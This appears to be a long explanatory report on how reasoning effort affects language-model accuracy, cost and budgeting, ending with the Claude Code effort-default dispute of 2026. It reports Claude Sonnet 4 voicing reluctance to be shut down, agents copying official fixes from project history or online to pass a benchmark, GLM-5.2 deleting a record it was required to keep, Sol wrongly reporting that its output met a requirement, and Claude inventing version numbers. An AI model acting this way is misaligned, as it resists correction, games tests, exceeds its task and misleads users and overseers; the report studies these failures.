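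**Self-preservation.** The last group of tests covered safety-relevant attitudes. In one, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and it must say whether it is okay with that. As forced reasoning got longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 per cent. The model tended to deny any sense of self-preservation when it answered without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget it often described a reluctance to stop helping and talking to people. It also questioned whether that preference was real.

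This is evidence of what Sonnet 4 wrote in a questionnaire, not that it would resist a shutdown. The effect also wasn't general. On the same test, o3's acceptance rose from 72 to 76 per cent and R1's stayed at about 71 to 72. Most of the other safety tests gave flat or noisy results.

Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find failures, so the results can't show how common overthinking is in ordinary use. In the same kind of comparison on standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer.

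### Did the length cause the errors?

Comparing five answers of naturally varying length to the same question can't show whether more thinking improves answers or makes them worse. The comparison does keep hard questions from making up most of the long answers. But attempts at the same question can also differ in difficulty. An attempt that begins badly takes longer to finish and is more likely to end in a wrong answer.

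Suppose a model starts a puzzle with a good method in 80 per cent of attempts. Those attempts take 1,000 tokens and are right 95 per cent of the time. The other attempts start with a poor method, run into contradictions, take 3,000 tokens and are right 40 per cent of the time. Out of five attempts, the shortest will be right about 95 per cent of the time and the longest about 58 per cent. Accuracy falls steeply with length, even though the extra 2,000 tokens may have led to the right answer in some attempts that would otherwise have failed.

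The forced version is better evidence because the tester changes the length of the reasoning. But an instruction to use every token may push a model that has already found the answer to look for something else to discuss. Gema and colleagues checked this with a third version, which gave a budget but said the model needn't use all of it. The Claude models still got worse on the counting questions with probability distractors, so longer reasoning probably did cause errors there. For R1's drop to 30 per cent and the falls on the natural logic puzzles, the long reasoning may have been only a sign that an attempt was going wrong.

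A later study from overlapping authors supports that second reading. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model's errors are consistent or random. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ between runs. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has high variance. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is random.

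The errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. For a set of science questions and a set of coding tasks, they split the attempts at each into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent.

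Raising the thinking budget, by contrast, improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A larger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct a mistake, while an unusually long answer at a fixed budget may mean the model is not making progress. A developer could therefore check unusually long answers without lowering the budget for the others.

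Random errors are also easier to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for a question with a fixed set of answers, but it is much less useful for an agent that has already deleted a file, because the agent usually can't go back and average several actions.

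Hägele and colleagues conclude from this that if advanced models fail mostly at random on long tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is limited in two ways. First, incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise while a model gets safer. If bias² falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and variance stays at 0.02, incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent although the total error has dropped by more than half. Second, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training objectives differed much from what the tests rewarded. Such tasks are unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to pursue the wrong goal consistently.

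### Do newer models still get worse?

On some tasks, more thinking improves one model's answers and makes another's worse. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models seven pictures from inside a piece of apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with hanging pendulums. The model had to work out which outside controls produced the changes at each of six steps, and an answer counted only if all six were right. When effort was raised from low to high, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on 200 such questions rose from 59.5 to 74.0 per cent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5 to 8.0 per cent, or from 31 right answers to 16.

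Effects also varied within one model. Sol's score rose from 40 to 100 per cent on a set of driven pendulums and fell from 70 to 50 per cent on a device that shows stress in transparent material. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two questions and could be chance. As a possible explanation, Lin and colleagues suggest that higher effort may draw attention to more details in the pictures without ensuring that the model reads them correctly, which would resemble the distractor problem.

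*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader comparison, using tasks in which an agent receives conflicting information from other agents. For example, one may report that a new software release is working while a live dashboard shows it failing. The agent must find out which is true, fix the problem and complete the handover within 20 steps. The table gives the share of 600 tasks that each model completed, with standard errors of up to about 1.8 percentage points.

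| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5% | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.3% | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.5% | 21.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
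| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

From low to high effort, four models gained between 2.3 and 7 points, and five changed by less than two points, too little to distinguish from chance. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash clearly got worse. An average can also hide losses on individual tasks, like those Sun and colleagues found when they raised the effort level.

Gemini 3.5 Flash failed because it kept repeating itself, looking for more information when it should have been acting on what it had. At high effort it used up its 20 steps on 89 per cent of the tasks, compared with 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Lai and colleagues attribute this to thinking loops that crowded out useful actions. Their command records for the 600 tasks show that Gemini 3.5 Flash searched its messages 2,707 times and sent 747, while Opus 5 searched 134 times and sent 1,502. Gemini's cost per completed task was about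 $6.75 at low effort and nearly $40 at high effort.

The step limit also affects accuracy. When Lai and colleagues raised it from 20 to 40, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 29.2 per cent of the tasks, up from 12.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5 gained less than two percentage points because it rarely needed the extra steps. A tester who sees accuracy fall at high effort should therefore repeat the test with a higher limit before concluding that more thinking caused the drop.

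## Do current models spend their thinking where it is worth most?

The rule for dividing a shared budget is to give extra compute to the question that would gain the most points from it. The models researchers tested in 2026 mostly don't follow this rule. They tend to take questions in the order given, misjudge how many tokens they will need, and, at high effort, use extra compute on tasks they can already solve at low effort.

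### An exam with one shared budget

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions. The prompt listed all the questions with their point values and stated one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The model could work in any order, skip questions and return to them later. Its reasoning stopped when the budget ran out, and it then gave its answers in a separate turn that didn't count towards the budget.

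Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens to answer three questions. The first is worth 2 points and takes 8,000 tokens, the second is worth 10 and takes 4,000, and the third is worth 12 and takes 5,000. If the model works in order, it solves the first question, runs out of tokens on the second and scores 2, but if it skips the first question, it has enough tokens to solve the other two and scores 22.

The seven models in the study were Alibaba's Qwen3 in three sizes, two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

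The table shows the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between the number of tokens a question received and three of its features, averaged over the models. Fan and colleagues adjusted the correlations with position and difficulty so that neither reflects the other.

| Correlation of tokens with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
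| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Later questions got fewer tokens, and this effect was larger on longer exams. Models also mostly worked through the questions in the printed order. The correlation between a question's position and when the model worked on it was between 0.66 and 0.69 at all three exam lengths.

Fan and colleagues take the falling figures for difficulty as a sign that models react to difficulty while working on a question but don't plan for it. The fall alone doesn't show this, because a good planner would also give hard questions fewer tokens when tokens are scarce. Easy questions usually offer more points per token. The order in which models work on the questions is better evidence, since a good planner would start with the easy ones. With five questions, the models showed no such tendency (the correlation between difficulty and order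 was −0.03), and with 20 they showed a slight one (0.18).

The clearest sign of failure is that models put almost the same effort into a 15-point question as into an equally hard 1-point question, even though the 15-point question deserved far more. Points in this comparison ranged from 1 to 15 and were unrelated to a question's difficulty or position.

### Which questions got the tokens

Fan and colleagues counted a question as worked on if the model wrote at least 200 tokens about it or took it up at least twice. By that measure, the five smaller models worked on 80 per cent of the questions in the shortest exams and 40 per cent in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions out of 10 and 4.7 out of 20. Some of this fall was unavoidable because the same budget had to cover more questions, so the models should be judged on whether they chose the right ones to work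 on.

To find out, Fan and colleagues treated each exam as a knapsack problem, in which someone with a bag of limited size picks the items that give the most value for the space they take. They had each model answer each question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens per question. They then divided the question's points by the number of tokens the model had used, counting wrong answers as zero. If a model had worked on six questions in an exam, they compared those six with the six that offered the most points per token.

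In ten-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the overlap was 0.59, the same as picking at random would give. The overlap with the questions printed earliest was 0.76. Nearly a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong even with a large token budget for that question alone. One attempt at a question on its own is a noisy measure of how many tokens it needs, and noise pulls any overlap towards chance, so the models may have chosen slightly better than chance. But when every question was worth the same and the order was random, the overlap was 0.47, below the 0.53 expected by chance, which noise can't explain.

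Changing the order of the questions lowered some models' scores sharply. In one version of the exam the easiest questions were worth the most and came first, so a model could simply work down the list. When the same exam began with the hardest questions, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still mostly followed the printed order, and their scores fell by 16 and 19 percentage points on average. The smaller models mostly scored about the same either way. At least one model could leave the printed order when there was a reason to. Qwen3-32B tended to work from the end of the hard-first list (a correlation of −0.25) and scored 40.7 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent when the easiest questions came first.

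Telling models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but didn't direct it to the questions worth more. One version of the prompt stated that questions differ in difficulty and told the model to plan its token use to get the highest total score. In 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions the five smaller models worked on from 40 to 54 per cent. The correlation between a question's position in the exam and the order in which models worked on it barely moved (0.64 to 0.60), and the correlation between the tokens used on a question and the points it was worth fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

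Fan and colleagues tested seven models on sets of questions with one shared budget, and on each question separately with an equal share of that budget. On average, the models scored 2.6 points higher with the shared budget when there were five questions, about the same with ten, and 5 points lower with 20, where all seven did worse. Poor rationing may not explain the whole loss, because separate prompts also keep the other questions from distracting a model.

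The pattern was similar, and in one respect stronger, when four of the models had to predict the output of short computer programs. They followed the printed order almost perfectly (0.99), and the tokens they spent had almost no correlation with points (0.02).

One might expect this from training that rewards a model for one question at a time, as most of the recipes described earlier do. Such training does not reward a model for leaving one question to work on a later one that is worth more.

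### Plans made before any solving

A model might be better at planning an exam than at working through it. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested planning alone. They first had each model answer every problem once, and recorded whether each answer was right and how many tokens it took. In a new session, they showed the model about 30 of those problems and gave it a budget of half the tokens it had used on them. The model had to list which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. The researchers then scored the plan against the recorded results, without running the model again.

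A score of 0 means a plan did as well as taking the problems in random order does on average, and a score of 1 means it did as well as the best possible plan. If random order solves 10 problems on average and the best plan solves 20, a plan that solves 11 scores 0.10 and one that solves 4 scores −0.60.

The plans scored 0.10 on average when the token figures were only advice and each problem used as many tokens as in its recorded attempt. They averaged −0.60 when the figures were binding, so that a problem earned its point only if the plan gave it at least as many tokens as that attempt had used. Both averages cover 20 models in 30 configurations, on tests of maths, science, code and specialist knowledge.

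The binding score was so low because the models expected to need far fewer tokens than they did. They gave too few to about 80 per cent of the problems they chose, typically around a quarter of what the recorded attempt had used. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta then kept the chosen problems and their order but divided the budget equally. This closed 57 per cent of the gap between the two scores, so an equal split worked better than the models' own estimates.

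Unsolvable problems weren't the main cause. In pools made up only of problems the model had already solved, the binding score was still negative in 66 of 71 cases.

The damage in practice is probably smaller than the −0.60 suggests, because a model told it has few tokens may find a shorter solution. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta had three models solve the problems again with the planned limits in the prompt. The models stayed within the limit only 6 to 37 per cent of the time, but all three answered more problems correctly than before. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 improved its accuracy from 8.8 to 17.1 per cent, though some of the gain may come from chance or the new prompt.

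Despite the averages, some models planned well. With reasoning on and the token figures treated as advice, GLM 5.1 scored 0.93 on code and 0.72 on science in a single round of plans. But better solvers weren't reliably better planners, and turning on reasoning raised accuracy without consistently improving the plans. It did help models leave out unanswerable questions, with ten models omitting an average of 26 per cent of them without extended reasoning and 47 per cent with it.

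In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in coding agents. They asked eight models to predict their own token use before starting a task. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model guessed too low. Human experts' estimates of difficulty weren't a good substitute, because they were only weakly related to the tokens an agent used.

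These studies all found that models can't predict their own compute use well enough to divide a compute budget. But every problem in *TRIAGE* was worth one point, so the evidence that models ignore stated value comes only from the exams, which covered a narrower set of models.

### The same task at every effort level

Even at a fixed effort level, a model can use less compute on easy tasks than on hard ones. To test whether models do this, Sun and colleagues ran the same tasks at each effort level on eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. The four sets of tasks were competition maths questions, graduate science questions, agent tasks in a computer terminal, and agent tasks repairing real software projects.

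Higher effort usually improved average scores. On the maths problems, for example, Luna's accuracy rose from 75.7 per cent at low to 96.7 per cent at xhigh. But models also failed some tasks that they had solved at lower effort. When Sol went from high to xhigh on the 89 terminal tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

Losses like these may be due to chance rather than harm from the extra thinking, because each agent task ran only once at each level. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of solving a task at either level. The probability that it succeeds at the lower level and fails at the higher is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent. If all 89 tasks were like that, about 14 would appear lost and another 14 gained, even though effort made no difference. Chance could easily produce Sol's eight and five.

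Agents vary widely from run to run on the same task. Bai and colleagues found that the largest token count among four runs of a coding task was typically twice the smallest, and that the gap could reach a factor of 30. On several tasks in *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored either close to the model's best or exactly zero. Its average score over twelve tasks rose from 0.27 at low effort to 0.48 at medium and stayed there at high, while the median kept rising to 0.50, because high effort did better than medium on a typical task but worse on a few.

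Sun and colleagues checked their result against another group's data, which covered 113 coding tasks with four runs at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up. Between high and xhigh, Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12. But a task with a 30 per cent chance of success on each run would be counted as lost 18 per cent of the time even if effort made no difference, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the losses were about as common as chance would produce. The study therefore shows that a customer who buys more effort may lose a task that less effort would have solved, but not that higher effort made any particular task less likely to succeed.

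The results on cost are firmer, since they concern only tasks that a model solved at every level. Extra effort couldn't have changed the outcome on these tasks, yet the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sol's figures are more typical. It cost 2.5 times as much at xhigh as at low on terminal tasks and about 4.5 times as much on software repairs. On the repairs, its average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 while model calls rose from about 15 to 28. Nearly half of the added cost came from input tokens.

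Turning reasoning off could also be expensive. In one agent setting, Luna made 21.5 calls per task with effort set to "none" and 5.4 with effort set to "low", and "none" cost 4.6 times as much. Turning reasoning off avoided the cost of reasoning tokens, but Luna needed many more steps to reach the same result.

### What agents did with the extra effort

Much of the extra work went into checking. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label each step the agents took. On terminal tasks that Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest levels, the average number of checking actions rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the number rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The added checks didn't change the result in either group.

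An agent's own checks can also fail to catch its mistakes. In one terminal task, Sol reported at its highest effort that its output met a numerical requirement, but the test's grading program rejected it. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 checked more at its maximum effort, but it also rewrote a project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep, while its lower-effort run kept the record. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* warns that a model can also find the right answer, keep verifying it and then abandon it. It advises users to lower the effort if that happens.

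High effort also changed how agents found answers. In the software repair test, some projects still contained the official fix in their stored history. Sol read that fix on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at xhigh, its second-highest setting. (The highest, max, was too expensive to test.) In one case, Sol wrote its own repair at xhigh, then found the official one, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched exactly. With reasoning off, it solved the same task without looking at the official fix, for $0.19 instead of $1.00.

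Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. Sol still tried to look up the answer online on 68.2 per cent of tasks at xhigh, compared with 9.1 per cent at low. The table shows the share of the 44 tasks solved in each version.

| Model | Original, lowest | Original, highest | Corrected, lowest | Corrected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
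| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 59.1% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

"Lowest" is the lowest level with reasoning on, and "highest" is the highest level tested. Sol and Sonnet 5 no longer benefited from higher effort once the fixes were out of reach, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still gained 16 to 18 points. With only 44 tasks, each figure could be off by about 14 points, but all eight models scored lower at their highest level in the corrected version than in the original. Looking for an existing fix is sensible in ordinary engineering, but in a test it can make models seem to solve problems better at higher effort when they are mostly getting better at finding existing fixes.

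### A service the buyer can't judge

Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, economists' term for a service whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, how much of it was needed. After a car repair, for example, the driver can see that the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part the mechanic fitted. Similarly, a user who sets a model's effort to xhigh can see that the program it wrote works, but doesn't know whether low effort would have produced the same result.

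Buyers can't always predict even what an effort setting will cost. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Sonnet 5 on 30 competition maths problems, five times each, with effort set to high and with the setting left out. Calls with the explicit setting cost about one cent more, and each right answer cost 8.7 cents, compared with 7.7 cents without it.

Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls. That would protect customers from inaccurate bills, but an accurate bill can still include thinking that made no difference, which customers can detect only by comparing levels. A company with thousands of similar tasks can run a sample at each level and measure the average benefit. Someone with a single question would have to pay for it twice to learn whether the first payment was too high, so effort is much more of a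 credence good for that person than for the company.

### Choosing effort before or after a first attempt

If no single level is best for every task, something has to choose between them. Sun and colleagues first had the model read the task description and name the lowest level at which it expected to succeed. These choices cost less than half a cent each, but they were no better overall than choosing a level at random. This fits the results on planning, since a model that can't forecast its token use has little basis for picking a level. *Ares* (2026) instead trains a small separate model to pick the lowest adequate effort for each step of an agent's work. This model's input includes the work so far as well as the task, which gives it better evidence of what the next step needs.

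Escalation mostly avoids the need to predict how much thinking a task requires. The model starts at its lowest thinking level and tries again at its highest only if a check rejects the first result. The table shows the results for two models on terminal tasks.

| Model | Success at the highest level | Success with escalation | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
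| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |

Escalation did at least as well as the highest level for every model on every test. It had to, because Sun and colleagues kept every low-effort success and added the high-effort successes on the remaining tasks. Sol did better at high than at xhigh, so its gain over its best single level was closer to 3 points than 6.

Whether escalation saves money depends on how often the first attempt works. If the low attempt costs a, the high one costs b, and the first succeeds with probability p, the average cost is a + (1 − p)b, so escalation saves money when p is greater than a/b. Sol's low attempts cost about 40 per cent as much as its xhigh ones on tasks it always solved, and they succeeded 76 per cent of the time, which suggests a saving of about 37 per cent. The actual saving was less than half of that, presumably because tasks that fail at first are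 more expensive than average. On the terminal tasks, escalation raised costs for four of the eight models, by as much as 88 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Escalation looked better when the user's waiting time was counted at the average US wage, which increased Terra's saving from 4.8 to 19.5 per cent.

Part of the benefit comes from having a second try. Sun and colleagues separated this part from the rest using the 113 coding tasks that had four runs per level.

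| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% for $1.69 | 76.8% for $3.80 | 79.9% for $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% for $3.81 | 59.0% for $10.99 | 64.2% for $17.61 |

Two attempts at xhigh solved the most tasks. For Sol, replacing the second low attempt with an xhigh one cost about $12 per additional task solved, and replacing the first as well cost about $73 per additional task solved. A customer should pay to replace both only if a solved task is worth more than about $73.

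Sun and colleagues compared both methods with an oracle, which picks the level that succeeded with the least compute on each task. No real system could do this, because it requires results known only afterwards. The oracle also benefits from luck. If a task has a 50 per cent chance of success at each of five levels, at least one run succeeds 97 per cent of the time and the oracle picks it, but a level chosen in advance would succeed only 50 per cent of the time. The gap between a real method and the oracle therefore overstates how much the method could improve by choosing levels better.

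### Why escalation needs a reliable checker

In these tests, questions were escalated according to the benchmark's own grader. Most users have no comparable check. If a less reliable check accepts a wrong answer, the model never makes the high-effort attempt. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time at low effort and the check accepts 55 per cent of its wrong answers. Then 16.5 per cent of all questions end with a wrong answer that passed the check, however good the model is at high effort.

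*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied systems in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over if a checker rejects the answer. On school maths, with GPT-4o mini as the checker, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12 per cent when the answering model had 0.5 billion parameters to 55 per cent when it had 14 billion. Better models made mistakes that were harder to spot. These models are old, but a cheap checker could have the same difficulty with a newer model.

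A stricter checker adds cost by rejecting right answers, which sends questions to the expensive model unnecessarily. On harder maths, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5 per cent of the wrong answers, but it rejected so many right ones that 46 per cent of all questions went to the expensive model, although only 39 per cent of the answers were wrong.

A company that also uses its checker to measure quality may not notice when the checker is failing. In one experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the cheap model on corrected versions of its rejected answers, which made it worse. The true error rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent, while the checker's estimate stayed at about 3 per cent. Some answers therefore need an independent check, such as review by a person or a test with known solutions.

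Even rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the second attempt is better. According to *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every rejected answer with a retry raises accuracy only if πR > (1 − π)D, where π is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, R is the share of those that the retry fixes, and D is the share of wrongly rejected answers that the retry spoils. With π = 0.6, R = 0.2 and D = 0.5, every 100 retries fix 12 answers and spoil 20.

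In that study, replacing 540 rejected answers raised the number of correct answers by only eight, too few to distinguish from chance. A checker that never rejected a right answer would have added 58 more. With the same checker, a retry that fixed twice the share of wrong answers would have added about as many.

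## Why do cheap default settings produce confident errors?

Under adaptive thinking, a model works further on its first answer only if it detects that the answer might be wrong. Escalation uses a separate checker to make that judgment, while adaptive thinking relies on the model's own confidence. An overconfident model therefore lets wrong answers through without a second attempt, as a lenient checker would.

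### Too sure to check

The earlier model has a 70 per cent chance of being right and can run a strong check. About 81 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones pass the check, so a pass raised the model's confidence to 95 per cent and a failure lowered it to 32.5 per cent.

Now suppose the answer still has a 70 per cent chance of being correct, but the model estimates 98 per cent. Passing the check would raise that estimate to 99.8 per cent, and failing would lower it to 91 per cent. The model needs 50 per cent confidence to answer when the penalty L is 1, and 90 per cent when L is 9. It would answer after either result at both penalties, so it calculates that the check has no value and answers without it.

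| Model's confidence | After a success | After a failure | Value it sees at L = 1 | Value it sees at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (accurate) | 95% | 32.5% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 97% | 45% | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 98.7% | 65% | 0 | 0.64 |
| 97% | 99.6% | 87% | 0 | 0.06 |
| 98% | 99.8% | 91% | 0 | 0 |

The first row gives the check's true value, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence. When the penalty for a mistake is small, mild overconfidence is enough to stop the checking, because the model's estimate of the check's value falls to zero at 83 per cent confidence. When the penalty is large, a moderately overconfident model overestimates the check's value, because its inflated confidence is close to the point where it would switch between answering and abstaining. Its confidence has to reach about 98 per cent before it stops checking altogether.

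At L = 9, the model loses 2 points on average by answering at once, whereas using the check properly would earn it 0.30. Making the model run the check wouldn't help by itself, because it would still give an answer that failed. Something outside the model has to withhold failed answers unless the check finds a better one.

Errors of this kind come without a warning. The confidence that makes a check look pointless makes a caveat look pointless too.

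Confident errors can also be hard to detect from averages. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 98 per cent confidence. It is right 98 per cent of the time on 900 of them, but only 70 per cent of the time on the other 100. It makes 18 errors in the first group and 30 in the second, so its overall accuracy is 95.2 per cent, less than three points below its stated confidence. Yet most of the errors come from the 100 questions where a check would have been worth running, and the model skips the check because it is as confident in those answers as in the rest.

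### What a lower setting adds

A lower effort setting makes this worse because it acts like a larger penalty on thinking. Suppose L = 1 and the penalty for running the check is 0.02 points. The model then runs it whenever its confidence is below 81 per cent. If the penalty is 0.10 points, the model runs it only below 74 per cent. A model that is 78 per cent confident when its true chance of being right is 70 per cent would run the check under the smaller penalty but answer immediately under the larger one, even though the check is worth 0.14 points, more than either penalty. At high effort, a model can therefore overestimate its accuracy by several percentage points and still catch its mistakes, while at low effort a much smaller overestimate can make it skip a worthwhile check.

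A language model follows a trained habit instead of making this calculation, but the example shows which habit a length penalty would reward in a model that estimates its own accuracy poorly. How honesty and calibration change with effort has to be measured, though Claude Opus 5.5 gave overly narrow ranges at medium effort in the heat-conduction tests, which fits this pattern.

### Claude Code, February to April 2026

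The best-documented public dispute about a default concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 9 February 2026, it made adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think, the default in Claude Code and set effort to high. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that adaptive thinking tends to work better than a fixed budget. That month Anthropic also hid the thinking from the screen, on the grounds that most people didn't look at it.

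Some users then found that Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March (Cherny gives the date as 3 March), Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which corresponded to an effort value of 85. It announced the change in a dialog box that let users opt out.

The most detailed of the complaints that followed came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Laurenzo found that Claude used to read several files before making a change but had started editing almost straight away. It made more mistakes and needed more correction. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Laurenzo called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Fortune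 (2026) added that cybersecurity professionals had warned of potentially dangerous code.

Cherny replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data. Session files stored on a user's machine no longer contained the hidden thinking, so an analysis of those files could undercount how much thinking the model had done. That may well explain part of Laurenzo's estimate that thinking depth had fallen by about 67 per cent. It doesn't explain the move from reading to editing, because hiding the thinking doesn't remove the tool calls. Laurenzo also dated the 67 per cent fall to late February, before the default changed, so any real decline by then must have had another cause. Adaptive thinking and a new model had both been introduced by that time, and either could have contributed.

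Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. AI Tool Briefing's *Claude's Hidden Performance Cut* quotes that day's changelog, which listed only Team, Enterprise, API-key and cloud customers, so individual subscribers may have waited longer. By 23 April, when Anthropic published its post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the default for every user was high, or xhigh on the new Opus 4.7. The company called the March decision "the wrong tradeoff".

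The post-mortem also traced the complaints to two other changes, which overlapped with the first or came soon after it.

| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Less thinking unless the user raised the level |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Claude forgot why it had made its choices and repeated itself |
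| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

Anyone who complained in early April could have been affected by the first problem, the second, or both. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, reported two weeks of sloppy work in mid-April, but he had set effort to max, so the default can't explain it. The episode is good evidence that users noticed a decline, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the decline came from medium effort.

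### The turns with no reasoning

Cherny found what may be a separate cause in five transcripts that one user had sent in of sessions that went wrong. Every request in them was already set to high effort, so the lower default did not cause the errors. Cherny wrote that Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made something up, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The invented details were a version number for the payment company Stripe's software interface, part of the identifier for a saved version of a project, and a list of software packages.

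An overconfident model would skip details like these because each is short, has a familiar form and looks like something to recall rather than work out. Claude couldn't have produced the right package list by reasoning alone, but a little reasoning might have led it to look the list up, which an agent can often do with a single command. Cherny thought adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to certain turns.

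But the evidence is only five transcripts from one person, who chose them because they had gone badly. Cherny didn't report how many turns without reasoning had turned out fine, so the pattern could be chance. If Claude skipped reasoning on 60 per cent of all turns and errors fell at random, three invented details would all land on such turns 22 per cent of the time. Even if the association is real, it might only mean that Claude skips reasoning when asked for small facts, which are also what it tends to invent.

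Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off as a temporary remedy, which gave the model a fixed thinking budget. One user reported a huge improvement. The user who had sent the transcripts tried it and at first got results as poor as before, including an answer Claude invented without researching anything. Neither user ran the same task with adaptive thinking on and off.

Cherny said his team was investigating with the people responsible for the model. The post-mortem about two weeks later listed three causes, none of which was skipped reasoning. By then the remedy of setting a fixed thinking budget no longer worked for the newest model, Opus 4.7, which doesn't accept one.

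*Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi's collection of early reactions, records similar complaints about that model in Anthropic's chat app. Ethan Mollick, who studies and writes about AI, found that it regularly treated anything other than maths and code as low effort, and so answered without thinking or searching the web. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked it to name the author of an unpublished piece she had written. It was right five times out of five through the API with maximum thinking, but it was unreliable in the app, where it sometimes succeeded only when she pressed it to think more. Another user reported that it invented links and a government form.

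Sean Strong, a product manager at Anthropic, replied to Mollick that the model was deciding when to think, as it had been trained to do, and that the company had not yet tuned this perfectly in the app. Several users said that it improved within days. Strong's reply acknowledges that the decision to think can go wrong, but it does not explain the invented details in Claude Code, which came from an earlier model in a different product.

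### How a slight drop on average can be a large one

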